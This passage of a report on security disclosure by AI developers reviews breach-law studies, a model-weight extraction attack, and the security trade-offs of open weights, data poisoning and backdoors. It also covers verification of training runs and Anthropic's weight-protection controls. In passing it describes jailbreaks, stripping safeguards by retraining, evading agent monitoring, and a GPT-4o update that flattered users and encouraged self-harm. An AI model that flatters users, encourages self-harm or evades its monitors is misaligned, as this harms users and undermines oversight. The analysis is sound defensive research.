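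The design could also hide part of a real effect. People who receive a letter may be more likely to complain to the Commission when something goes wrong, which would raise the count. The laws also protect a state's residents wherever the company is based. If a national chain improved its security because of California's law, customers in every state would have benefited, and a comparison between states can't detect that. So the estimate probably reflects what consumers did after a warning more than what companies did to prevent further breaches.

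Kesari (2024) studied the same question with synthetic control, a newer method that compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. According to the abstract, which Public Citizen posted, the effect depended on what the law required. Requiring companies to notify people and letting victims sue each had a small effect. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well cut identity theft reports by about 10%. Requiring them to report even low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4%.

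One possible reason for the rise is that people who get too many warnings stop reading them, as critics of the laws feared as early as 2005. The Kansas City Fed's own analysis also linked some legal provisions to less identity theft and others to more. But it is hard to be confident about the effect of any one provision, because there are only 50 states and many provisions overlap.

Identity theft is an indirect measure of security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* looks at breaches themselves and finds no fall in their number or size after states passed the laws. Romanosky and colleagues had deliberately avoided this measure because companies could keep breaches quiet before a law but had to announce them afterwards, so the count can rise even while security improves. Breaches might therefore have fallen although the paper found no change.

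If the laws work by frightening companies, customers have to punish the ones that lose data. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for such punishment at Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, after thieves stole 56 million of its customers' card numbers in 2014. The company seems to have learned of the theft only when a journalist reported it. The researchers compared 20 weeks of debit card sales at 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles and 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could easily switch only if a competitor was nearby.

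They found no evidence of a decline, and suggested that the laws may be ineffective. However, the data don't rule out a substantial loss. The estimated effect on sales is zero, but its standard error is about 9%, so the data are compatible with anything from a relative fall of 16% to a relative rise of 19%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and excludes a relative fall of much more than 5%. Neither estimate would show a loss that affected both groups of stores equally.

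Other research that the two teams review is mixed. In one study, a retailer's customers spent less through the sales channel that was breached, but the effect wore off and some of them moved to the retailer's other channel. In another, share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a 2007 study in which companies appeared to invest in security after the laws came in, even though the evidence that breaches drive customers away is weak. Managers may fear the publicity more than the sales figures justify.

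Private disclosure can also prompt firms to improve their security. Hydari and colleagues mention a study in which firms did so after researchers told them about their vulnerabilities, even though nobody had warned their customers.

### What companies write about their own security

Publishing an account of a company's security controls differs from announcing a flaw or a breach. The closest parallel is the section of an American annual report in which a listed company describes the risks to its business. In *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) examined whether the wording of the security risks was related to later breaches reported in the news. They trained a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the text of the reports. In about 77% of cases, the tree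 correctly matched the wording to whether a breach followed.

Companies that disclosed how they reduced their risks were less likely to appear in later reports of breaches. Investors' reactions to news of a breach also varied with what the company had disclosed beforehand.

This pattern does not show that writing about precautions prevents breaches. Companies with good defences have more of them to write about, which alone would produce the pattern. Attackers may also have read the reports and gone elsewhere, although nothing in the study shows that they did. Some companies that appear safe may have had breaches that they never noticed or that no journalist covered.

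An investor or customer can use the wording as a clue even if it has no effect on attackers, but a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know that effect, which the study can't establish. The result also doesn't show how much detail is useful, because a company can describe its precautions in general terms.

Later work has mostly continued in the same direction. In a dissertation on reports from 2011 to 2019, Binkley grouped companies into three kinds of "IT risk culture" by how they wrote about security, and compared the groups' breaches. Recent studies have not settled whether more detailed filings lead to more attacks on the companies that write them.

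The best hint of how disclosure affects attacks comes from research on security spending. According to Hydari and colleagues, a study by Li and others found that investment in IT security reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. Li and others attributed the increase to sophisticated hackers, who are drawn to highly digitalised organisations and treat security spending as a clue to which targets are worth attacking. If they are right, a developer that advertises unusually strong protection for a model may also be signalling how valuable the model is.

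Another possible explanation is that organisations that spend more on security usually monitor their systems better, so they may discover breaches that others miss. They may also have increased spending because they expected to become targets. The study also concerned what organisations bought, and a published description of their security might give attackers more or less information than those purchases did.

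### Recovering part of a production model

In at least one well-documented case in AI, researchers disclosed a weakness and developers responded. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a paying customer could recover some of a commercial model's weights through its public interface.

Researchers recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in fees. The final layer converts the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. The recovery also revealed the models' widths, which OpenAI had not published. A model's width is how many numbers it uses internally to represent a token, and it was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also worked out the exact width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost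 less than $2,000.

The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting the layers, checked the results with the company, and deleted the data. They also told the other affected services before publishing. The paper explains the method in full but omits the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The outcome was about as good as disclosure can produce, because outsiders found a weakness, the companies had time to respond, and other developers could read about the problem and check their own interfaces. A developer can also change its interface for all its customers at once, which avoids the long wait for updates that Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found among Apache users.

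But one case can't show how much publication contributed. The companies might have made the same changes after a private report alone, and nobody knows how many people had already used the method. The stakes were also fairly low, because a thief who has one layer still can't run the model. A similar paper on how to copy all the weights would call for more caution. Neither company had chosen to reveal anything about its defences, so the case is evidence for letting outsiders test a developer's products, but only weak evidence for publishing how its internal security works.

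### What applies to the theft of weights

The findings on software flaws apply most directly to the commercial products that a developer uses. When someone publishes a flaw in a developer's network equipment, the developer should expect attacks to start sooner, particularly in a busy week, and should assume that attackers are also studying any patch that arrives. Installing patches quickly can limit the harm, but a developer that takes six months, like many of the firms in the Apache study, would be unwise to disclose publicly which products it uses.

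Skilled thieves may behave very differently from the attackers in most of these data. In *Choice and Chance*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2009) model how attackers come to compromise an organisation. Ransbotham's thesis, which develops the same ideas, distinguishes opportunistic attacks, in which the attacker looks for any machine with a weakness he can exploit, from deliberate attacks, in which he chooses an organisation and then looks for a way in. In a year of alerts, the two kinds of attack spread in different patterns but sometimes converged on the same target.

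Opportunistic attackers give up on a flaw when too few machines still have it, but a team trying to steal one developer's weights needs only that developer to be vulnerable. The finding that full disclosure shortens the life of attacks may therefore not hold for such a team, which could use what it has learned and then try another route. An unchanged total number of attacks is also not very reassuring, because one success is enough, and theft becomes more likely if more of the attempts come before the developer fixes the flaw.

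The pressure to repair flaws should carry over best from software to the parts of an AI system that outsiders can examine. Customers can test a model's interface and publish what they find, as Carlini's team did, but they can't test the computer network that stores the weights. Its operators therefore rarely face the threat of publicity that seems to have hurried software vendors. A developer could recreate some of that pressure by giving an outside reviewer access and agreeing in advance that the reviewer may publish if repairs are late. No study has tested this arrangement for weights.

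Disclosing the theft of a model would not give customers the benefit that consumers got in the breach studies. Someone who learns that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, but a developer's customers can do nothing similar about a stolen model. They may not even mind the theft much, since the service they pay for still works. Shoppers did not clearly abandon Home Depot after it lost their own data, so a developer has little reason to fear that customers will leave over the loss of its weights.

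Kesari's result for regulators is more encouraging, because a regulator can press a company to improve without waiting for its customers to care. But the result comes from consumer data breaches, which are common enough for a regulator to compare companies. Thefts of model weights are rare, and the regulator would need expert staff to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions.

Such passages in annual reports could also stop being a sign of strong security if customers or governments rewarded AI developers for them, since developers with weak security could write them too.

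Better data would help answer some of these questions. Developers can count attempts to copy their models through public interfaces, and could compare the counts before and after they publish information about their defences. Thefts by intelligence services are much harder to study, because few of the state attacks known to RAND's experts became public. If no theft comes to light after a developer publishes its controls, that is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

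## Deciding whether to publish weights, training data and code

A developer can publish the model itself as well as describe it and its defences, and this gives outsiders more than any other security disclosure. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets every layer, whereas Carlini's team, working from the outside, recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI models.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) reviews research on how releasing a model's components affects security. It covers three components that a developer can release separately: the weights, the training data and the pipeline. The pipeline is the code for preparing the data and for training, testing and running the model, together with its documentation. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have none of these components open. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 have open weights only. A smaller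 group, including OLMo from the American institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus, has all three open. The researchers knew of no notable model whose developer published the data or pipeline but kept the weights private.

People often call all downloadable models open source, which is misleading for most of them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that *open source* used to mean access to the complete blueprint. Open weights are only the finished product.

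### Four attackers

Zingg and colleagues consider four kinds of attacker, each with a counterpart in ordinary software. None of the four steals models, because anyone can download these models for free.

| Attacker | What the attacker might do | Counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Get the model to give harmful help (a jailbreak), or hide instructions in a web page that someone else's model will read (prompt injection) | Malicious user |
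| Outside poisoner | Post corrupt text where developers collect training data, or pass off a doctored copy of a model as the original | Supply-chain attacker |
| Malicious insider | Slip bad training data past colleagues so that the model writes insecure code | Malicious insider |
| Dishonest developer | Release a model that secretly sends users' data back to the company | Malicious vendor |

Publishing a program's source code can help against all four, but Zingg and colleagues argue that publishing a language model does not. The benefit is disputed even for software, and they cite a 2011 study that found no significant difference in the number or severity of flaws between open- and closed-source programs.

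### Weights

Open weights help malicious users most. They can examine the model's internals, and attacks that use this access often succeed where attacks through an interface fail. They can also cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Some attacks that researchers developed on open models also worked on unrelated models, so releasing one model's weights can make other models easier to attack, even if their developers published nothing. But open weights add less danger than these attacks suggest, because jailbreaks through an ordinary interface already succeed often.

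A developer cannot supervise a downloaded copy of its model any more than it can supervise a stolen one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The most promising defence is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. One team's filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole fields of science or engineering gives fairly durable protection, while removing toxic language or narrow topics does not. Results are inconsistent, though, and a filter that researchers tried on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss did little. Hacking is an especially difficult case because defenders need much of the same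 knowledge as attackers.

Attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data work only slightly better with the weights than without them, according to Zingg and colleagues. The attacks work better on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller set of data. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records should therefore be much warier of publishing the weights than a company that trained a model on public web pages.

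Publishing weights also helps defenders. They can scan the model for signs of tampering and detect a doctored copy by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the developer's, though many users won't bother to do this.

### Training data

An attacker who reads the training data can see which kinds of request the safety training covered thinly, and concentrate on those.

Publishing training data lets many people look for poisoned documents, but they may well not find them. A few such documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, and the training data of a leading model is far too large for anyone to inspect closely. Attackers can also disguise the documents. Examining the model may not help either, because theorists have shown that some backdoors would be undetectable even to someone with full access to it. If a reviewer does find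 a poisoned document, the developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that it collected the document from the web without noticing the poison.

Some developers publish a list of links to their training data instead of the data itself. Whoever controls a linked site can change its content later, so reviewers may not see what the developer's model learned from, and anyone who trains a new model from the list may collect harmful data.

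Open training data is useful for testing. Users can search it for the questions in a well-known benchmark to check whether the model had seen the answers. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) explains that evaluators can also choose safety tests they know are new to the model. If the data is secret, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what the model was trained on.

The strongest reason to withhold training data is probably legal. When the data is public, anyone can search it for their own writing or personal details and use what they find in a lawsuit. Zingg and colleagues report that this risk has already led developers to publish less. Withholding the data doesn't fully protect it, however, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models.

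### Training code

The pipeline is mostly ordinary software, so the usual argument that publishing code lets more people find problems in it applies. Reviewers could spot malicious loading scripts, which researchers have found bundled with models on sharing platforms. They could also spot code that feeds a model its training data in a manipulative order, which can poison the model even if none of the text is poisoned.

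Attackers gain most from the details of filters and guardrails. An attacker who knows how a developer filters its training data can write poisoned text that passes the filter. This is a serious problem for an open-weight model, because data filtering is one of the few safeguards that can survive release. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a filter should work even if attackers know its design, but present filters partly depend on secrecy. A developer could reasonably publish its training and loading code while withholding the exact filtering rules, although outsiders couldn't then reproduce the whole process.

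### Checking that the components belong together

Even if a developer publishes its weights, training data and code, users need to know that the weights came from that data and code. Otherwise a dishonest developer could publish clean data and release weights trained on something else.

With a reproducible build, anyone can check that a program matches its published source code by building it themselves and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the version the developer distributes. The same check doesn't work for leading models, because very few organisations could afford to retrain one, and the new weights wouldn't match the originals anyway.

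Two runs of the same training code on different chips end with slightly different weights, even if nobody tampers with either run, because computers round numbers. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 equals 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) equals 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

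Proof-of-learning is designed to tolerate these differences. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next set, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the saved weights. The method was also meant to expose thieves, who would have the weights but no training record. Forging a record was supposed to take as much computation as training the model.

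Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forging a record can take far less work than that. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version until researchers better understand how neural networks learn. Zingg and colleagues therefore consider the method too fragile to rely on.

Another approach, verifiable training, removes the differences by fixing the order of every calculation. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Anyone can repeat a single training step on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches exactly. The method made training about five times slower than usual.

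Repeating the entire run on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. OPEN-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens, at about 4.7 million per step, or roughly 85,000 steps. If a developer had tampered with one step, a volunteer who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of catching it, so the volunteers would together need to check most of the steps to be likely to find it. Even if every step matched, that would show only that the developer used the published data, which might itself contain a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues add that the method isn't yet efficient enough for the largest models and is demanding for the verifier.

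A zero-knowledge proof of training could let a developer show that it followed a stated procedure on a fixed set of data without revealing the data or the weights. Zingg and colleagues consider these proofs too demanding for the developer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 85,000 steps would take nearly two and a half years, and a step in training a large language model involves far more calculation.

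Liang and colleagues' method needs less computation because it proves something more modest. The developer commits to a set of weights, an auditor then chooses a test, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve. Proving the main calculations took under a minute for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A developer could use this to support a claim about a closed model, but a model with a backdoor would pass any test that didn't contain the trigger.

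Attested training relies on hardware instead of mathematics. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the code that the developer loads, and the code adds fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced. The hardware signs this report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A user can then compare the report with the published files.

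This moves the user's trust from the developer to the chip manufacturer, and Zingg and colleagues note that the technique has so far worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. In *PAL*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues used it to train a 124-million-parameter model and to fine-tune models of up to 8 billion parameters. Producing the evidence added at most 2.3% to the fine-tuning time, on top of any slowdown from the protected environment itself. The size limit may not last, because large models need many processors working together, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that also encrypts the links between processors.

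Physical access is a harder problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues assumed that nobody would tamper with the machine, but *TEE.fail* showed that such tampering could break the confidentiality of protected data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its product was never meant to stop physical attacks, and Intel (2025) took the same position. That may be acceptable to a customer who rents a server in somebody else's guarded building, but it is much less reassuring when the developer is the suspect and keeps the server in its own data centre. Attested training would be more convincing if an independent company housed the machines.

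None of these problems makes a closed model more trustworthy. Someone who uses a closed model over the internet can't inspect its data or code, and can't be sure the company is running the model it advertises. Zingg and colleagues show that openness does less for language models than for software, but a user who distrusts the developer can still check more of an open model than of a closed one.

### Repairing a published model

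A flaw in a language model is harder to fix than a flaw in an ordinary program, where the developer can usually change a few lines of code and users who install the update are safe. Developers can fine-tune the model or try to make it unlearn the flaw, but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods often fail and sometimes only hide it. To be certain the flaw is gone, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive.

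Distributing a repaired model is difficult too. People who run downloaded models offline may never hear of an update, and those who have modified their copy may find that the new version breaks their changes. Above all, people who use a model to do harm, such as planning an attack with a jailbroken model, have no reason to replace the vulnerable version, and their victims can't protect themselves by installing the update.

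Anderson's result that openness helps attackers and defenders equally depends on the owner fixing each bug as soon as a tester finds it. Downloaded copies of a model may never receive the fix, so attackers can keep exploiting the flaws that honest researchers publish.

Casper and colleagues give an example of how publishing weights limits a developer's ability to withdraw a flawed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because users have their own copies.

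Closed models are no easier to retrain, but their developers can block a known attack at the interface while they work on a better fix. A developer that plans to publish weights has to test the model first, and should include tests of what it can do after a determined person has retrained it. Casper and colleagues also discuss releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it through an interface and publishing the weights only if no serious problems appear.

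### The security case for openness

Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from studying open models, and Zingg and colleagues note that many of the findings also applied to closed ones. Attacks that transfer between models are therefore useful to defenders too, if the closed model's developer learns of them in time. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent safety researchers study a model that was close to the best at the time.

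Users of an open-weight model can add their own guardrails and keep confidential data on their own machines, and nobody can take the model away from them. In 2026, US export controls temporarily cut off access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Losing its main tool during an attack could be disastrous for a security team. A Royal Australian Air Force summary mentions a recent incident in which defenders used models on their own machines for analysis that closed systems did not provide.

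Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more broadly that attackers share their techniques, so defenders who each work alone with proprietary tools will fall behind. It recommends open security reviews, published threat models and shared databases of vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for sharing, but a company could follow most of these recommendations without publishing any weights. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, since it earns its revenue from hosting them.

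Commercial interests affect the whole debate. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many other companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights, which IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprinted. The signatories say that open weights lower costs and free customers from dependence on one supplier, but concede that they carry "real and distinct risks". Nvidia then founded an alliance to develop open security tools. According to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Google and OpenAI had backed the letter but did not join the alliance.

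Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, disputed the claim that openness inherently favours defenders. But its chief executive, Amodei (2026), does not want to ban open-weight models, and in *Our position on open-weights models* he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The two camps therefore disagree mainly about which capabilities are too dangerous to release and who should decide.

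Whether publishing is safe depends partly on what attackers can already download. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks that open-weight models are improving so fast that nobody can reserve powerful hacking abilities for trustworthy users. If he is right, a developer whose model is no better than those already available adds little danger by publishing it. The argument is much weaker for a developer with the world's strongest model, because six months is long enough for defenders to find and repair many flaws in ordinary software before attackers get an equally capable model.

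### Matching the release to its users

Zingg and colleagues suggest different levels of openness for different situations. They think open weights with closed data and a closed pipeline may be best for users who want to run and customise a model themselves, since publishing the data would expose the developer to lawsuits and publishing the pipeline might help attackers. They lean towards a closed model for users with little technical skill, who would gain little from openness but still face its risks. If a government requires an audit, the developer can show the auditor everything without publishing it.

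These are judgements based on a review of other people's studies. The researchers ran no experiments of their own, and they say nobody has yet measured how much risk each component adds. The balance could also shift quickly. If attested training came to work for the largest models, users could confirm which data had gone into the weights, and publishing the data would improve security much more than it does now.

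## What developers now publish about their security

Fifteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to protect the weights of their proprietary and unreleased models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises, and 11 of them scored zero on weight security.

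The researchers asked three yes-or-no questions about each company: did it describe its cybersecurity for weights, did it run a programme to detect insider threats, and did it limit access to the weights to staff who needed it? A company earned a point only if the researchers found enough evidence for a yes in one of its own documents by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company had weak security, or even that it had published nothing about it. The companies had never promised to publish proof of their security, so some may have kept their commitments without showing it publicly.

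Signatories scored an average of 17% on weight security, earning about eight of the 48 available points between them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned all of those points, about half of what the five could have earned. Some signatories that scored zero hardly develop models of their own, so their scores matter little. Meta's zero matters more. Meta was the only one of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to score zero. It gives away the weights of many models, but the promise also covered models it had not released.

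Wang and colleagues accepted that a company might stay silent for security reasons, but thought companies could probably disclose a little more without harming their security, finances or reputation.

### The effect of asking

Companies publish more when someone asks them directly. For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, researchers scored ten companies using the information they could find, and the average was 37 out of 100. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which could include unpublished information, and the average rose to 58. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. If each of those answers earned a point, the new disclosures would account for about four-fifths of the 21-point rise, although the two editions covered different sets of companies.

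In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average transparency score fell to 41.

Refusals explain only part of that fall. The researchers had changed the questions and made several harder. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four companies averaged about 21. Without them the overall average would have been about 49. Anthropic and Mistral had written reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for them. Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic only 5, perhaps because Anthropic already had more material on its website. Meta lost 29 points even though it wrote its own report.

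A customer or regulator who can't find a fact about a developer's security should therefore ask for it before concluding that the developer is hiding it. A company may also answer some requests and not others. Anthropic didn't write a report for the Index in 2025, but it answered a questionnaire from a different group of researchers in 2026.

IBM's results also show how much a company's score depends on the questions asked. IBM scored zero on weight security in the White House study, then 95 on the 2025 Index, the highest score any company has received. It may have disclosed more in the meantime, but most of the Index's questions are not about weight theft.

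### Anthropic's account of its controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is probably the fullest public description of how a leading developer guards its weights. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's name for the protections it gives models that might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. ASL-3 differs from SL3 on RAND's scale.

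Anthropic wrote at some length about four of its more than 100 new controls. The first, the cap on outgoing data, was the one it considered unusual. To set the cap, staff had to learn what data normally left the secure systems, which made strange traffic easier to notice. But Anthropic called the cap "preliminary" and expected that it would only become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult over time. This may be why it didn't publish the rate, since thieves could use a cap that is still too high to work out how much they can take.

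The second control requires two people to authorise access to the weights. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic didn't say how many employees may request access, a number that would help outsiders judge the risk from insiders.

The third allows only approved software to run on staff machines. Anthropic said only that this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The fourth governs changes to the code that handles weights and security. Developers must sign their changes cryptographically, named teams own the most important files, and some changes need extra reviewers, though Anthropic didn't say which. Claude helps review routine changes.

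Anthropic mentioned many other measures in a few words each, including decoy systems to catch intruders and a list of vetted hardware suppliers. The only staffing figure it gave was that security and related roles made up 5.2% of its employees, just inside the 5 to 10% it had expected to need.

The report also helps with a question that the bare number of controls left open, which is how many of RAND's nine categories of attack they cover. Anthropic listed six routes to the weights:

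- employees' devices
- suppliers
- physical attacks
- cloud systems
- the misuse of limited access to gain more
- the removal of data

These correspond to most of RAND's categories. They omit distillation, which RAND includes under attacks specific to AI. They include human intelligence only as the coercion of employees, under physical attacks, and don't mention bribery.

Anthropic said that outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but it didn't name the auditors or describe the improvements. It also holds four security certifications, including ISO 27001, which cover general management and security practices. Unlike RAND's scale, they don't rate how well a company could resist a thief of a given strength. Professional testers simulate attacks on Anthropic's systems, but the company didn't publish their results.

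Anthropic admitted that some of its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce. Both customers and thieves would want to know how many there were. Anthropic could have published the number without saying where they were, and then shown whether it was falling.

### The 2026 risk reports

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, it described ten controls on model weights. Most were already public in 2025, but at least one number was new: staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Publishing this number is safe because the control works just as well if someone with a stolen login knows that their time may be limited.

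The August report lists the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but withheld the caveats from the public version and didn't say which controls they concerned. In February, it marked only one control, the two-person rule, as having some content removed.

This could mean that Anthropic has become more secretive, or that its staff wrote a franker private version, with more weaknesses to remove from the public one. Either way, the public list has become harder to use, because a reader who knows that six of ten controls have caveats, but not which six, can't rely fully on any of them.

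Anthropic was more open about security across the industry in the August report, where it said that no leading developer, itself included, could stop the most capable state attackers. It said the problem may get worse because it is adding computing power from several suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and because its efforts to check customers and prevent distillation make theft a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model.

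### How other developers compare

Three outside studies allow a rough comparison of what developers disclose: the White House study, the Transparency Index and the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the third, seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the table, a dash means that the study did not cover the company.

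| Developer | Some evidence on weight security by end of 2024 | Wrote its own report for the 2025 Transparency Index | Published a safety framework by June 2026 | Grade for information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | – | – | – |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | D+ |
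| xAI | – | No | Yes | D |
| Alibaba | – | No | No | D |
| Z.ai | – | – | No | D |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | D- |
| Mistral | – | No | Not a full one | D- |

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for dealing with severe risks. The Future of Life Institute found that the five American companies it graded had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It also found that these frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who can stop a release. These gaps can leave outsiders with little to check, even in a long framework.

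The grades for information sharing cover things like incident reports and the instructions a company gives its models. None of the Institute's 37 indicators is devoted to the theft of weights. Better disclosure doesn't necessarily mean better protection. Anthropic has a better grade than OpenAI, but the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that both were at or just below RAND's SL3.

The Institute found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no safety framework, and attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Developers of open-weight models have less reason to discuss theft, but they may still have unreleased models and customers' data to protect. Alibaba has a security team that works alongside the team responsible for its Qwen models, so its lack of disclosure doesn't mean it does no security work.

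On the Transparency Index, Anthropic earned a point for disclosure on all but two of the questions where OpenAI did. One of the two was about bug bounties for AI flaws, although Anthropic had described such a programme in its ASL-3 report.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic has explained more often than most companies why it withholds security details. Its reasons vary, but the most common is that the details would help attackers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) says it removed some passages to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". When it published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to offer insight "without compromising our defenses against potential threats".

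Those plans listed 17 kinds of control. In one of them, Anthropic said it would plant fake model weights on its systems to catch intruders. Publishing this defence doesn't weaken it, because thieves still don't know where the fakes are, and they now have to consider that any file they find may be worthless and may have set off an alarm.

A second reason for secrecy is commercial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from revealing proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Some competitors publish such details. Anyone who downloads a DeepSeek or Qwen model can see its size and architecture, and in 2024 AI21 Labs published the amount of computation behind its flagship model, though it did not do so in 2025. Secrecy about architecture probably hinders competitors more than thieves, who may be able to work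 out the architecture from stolen weights.

IBM answered six of the Index's questions that no other company answered adequately, which suggests that developers often leave questions unanswered by choice. Some developers may be unable to answer them safely, since thieves may find Claude or GPT more attractive than IBM's models. But a developer that refuses should be able to explain how its case differs from IBM's.

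According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also left certain weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents out of the August report to keep them out of search engines and training data. It was concerned that future models might otherwise learn how to avoid the monitoring. In the ASL-3 report, by contrast, Anthropic said it described many controls only briefly to save space and because security professionals already knew them.

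Some of the explanations are too general to assess. In February Anthropic gave "public safety considerations" as the reason for removing both a few words about the two-person rule and an entire appendix. Under its current policy, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it briefly, but it warns that many justifications will be very high-level.

Outsiders have checked some of these decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That review covered the automation of research, not the protection of weights. For the August report, Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, whether the company had removed too much from the draft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor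 chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its conflict of interest. The model had access to internal messages and code, which is more than most outside reviewers get, but a customer has little reason to treat its review as independent.

### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for severe risks. The policy required a model under ASL-3 to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate espionage teams, but not states that specifically target Anthropic or about ten other groups with similar abilities.

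A critic later argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise, which covered corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of cloud companies. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and, under a later agreement, Microsoft, all of which have something to gain from a competitor's model. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, a corporate espionage team could get physical access to the machines that run Claude. The critic thought that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

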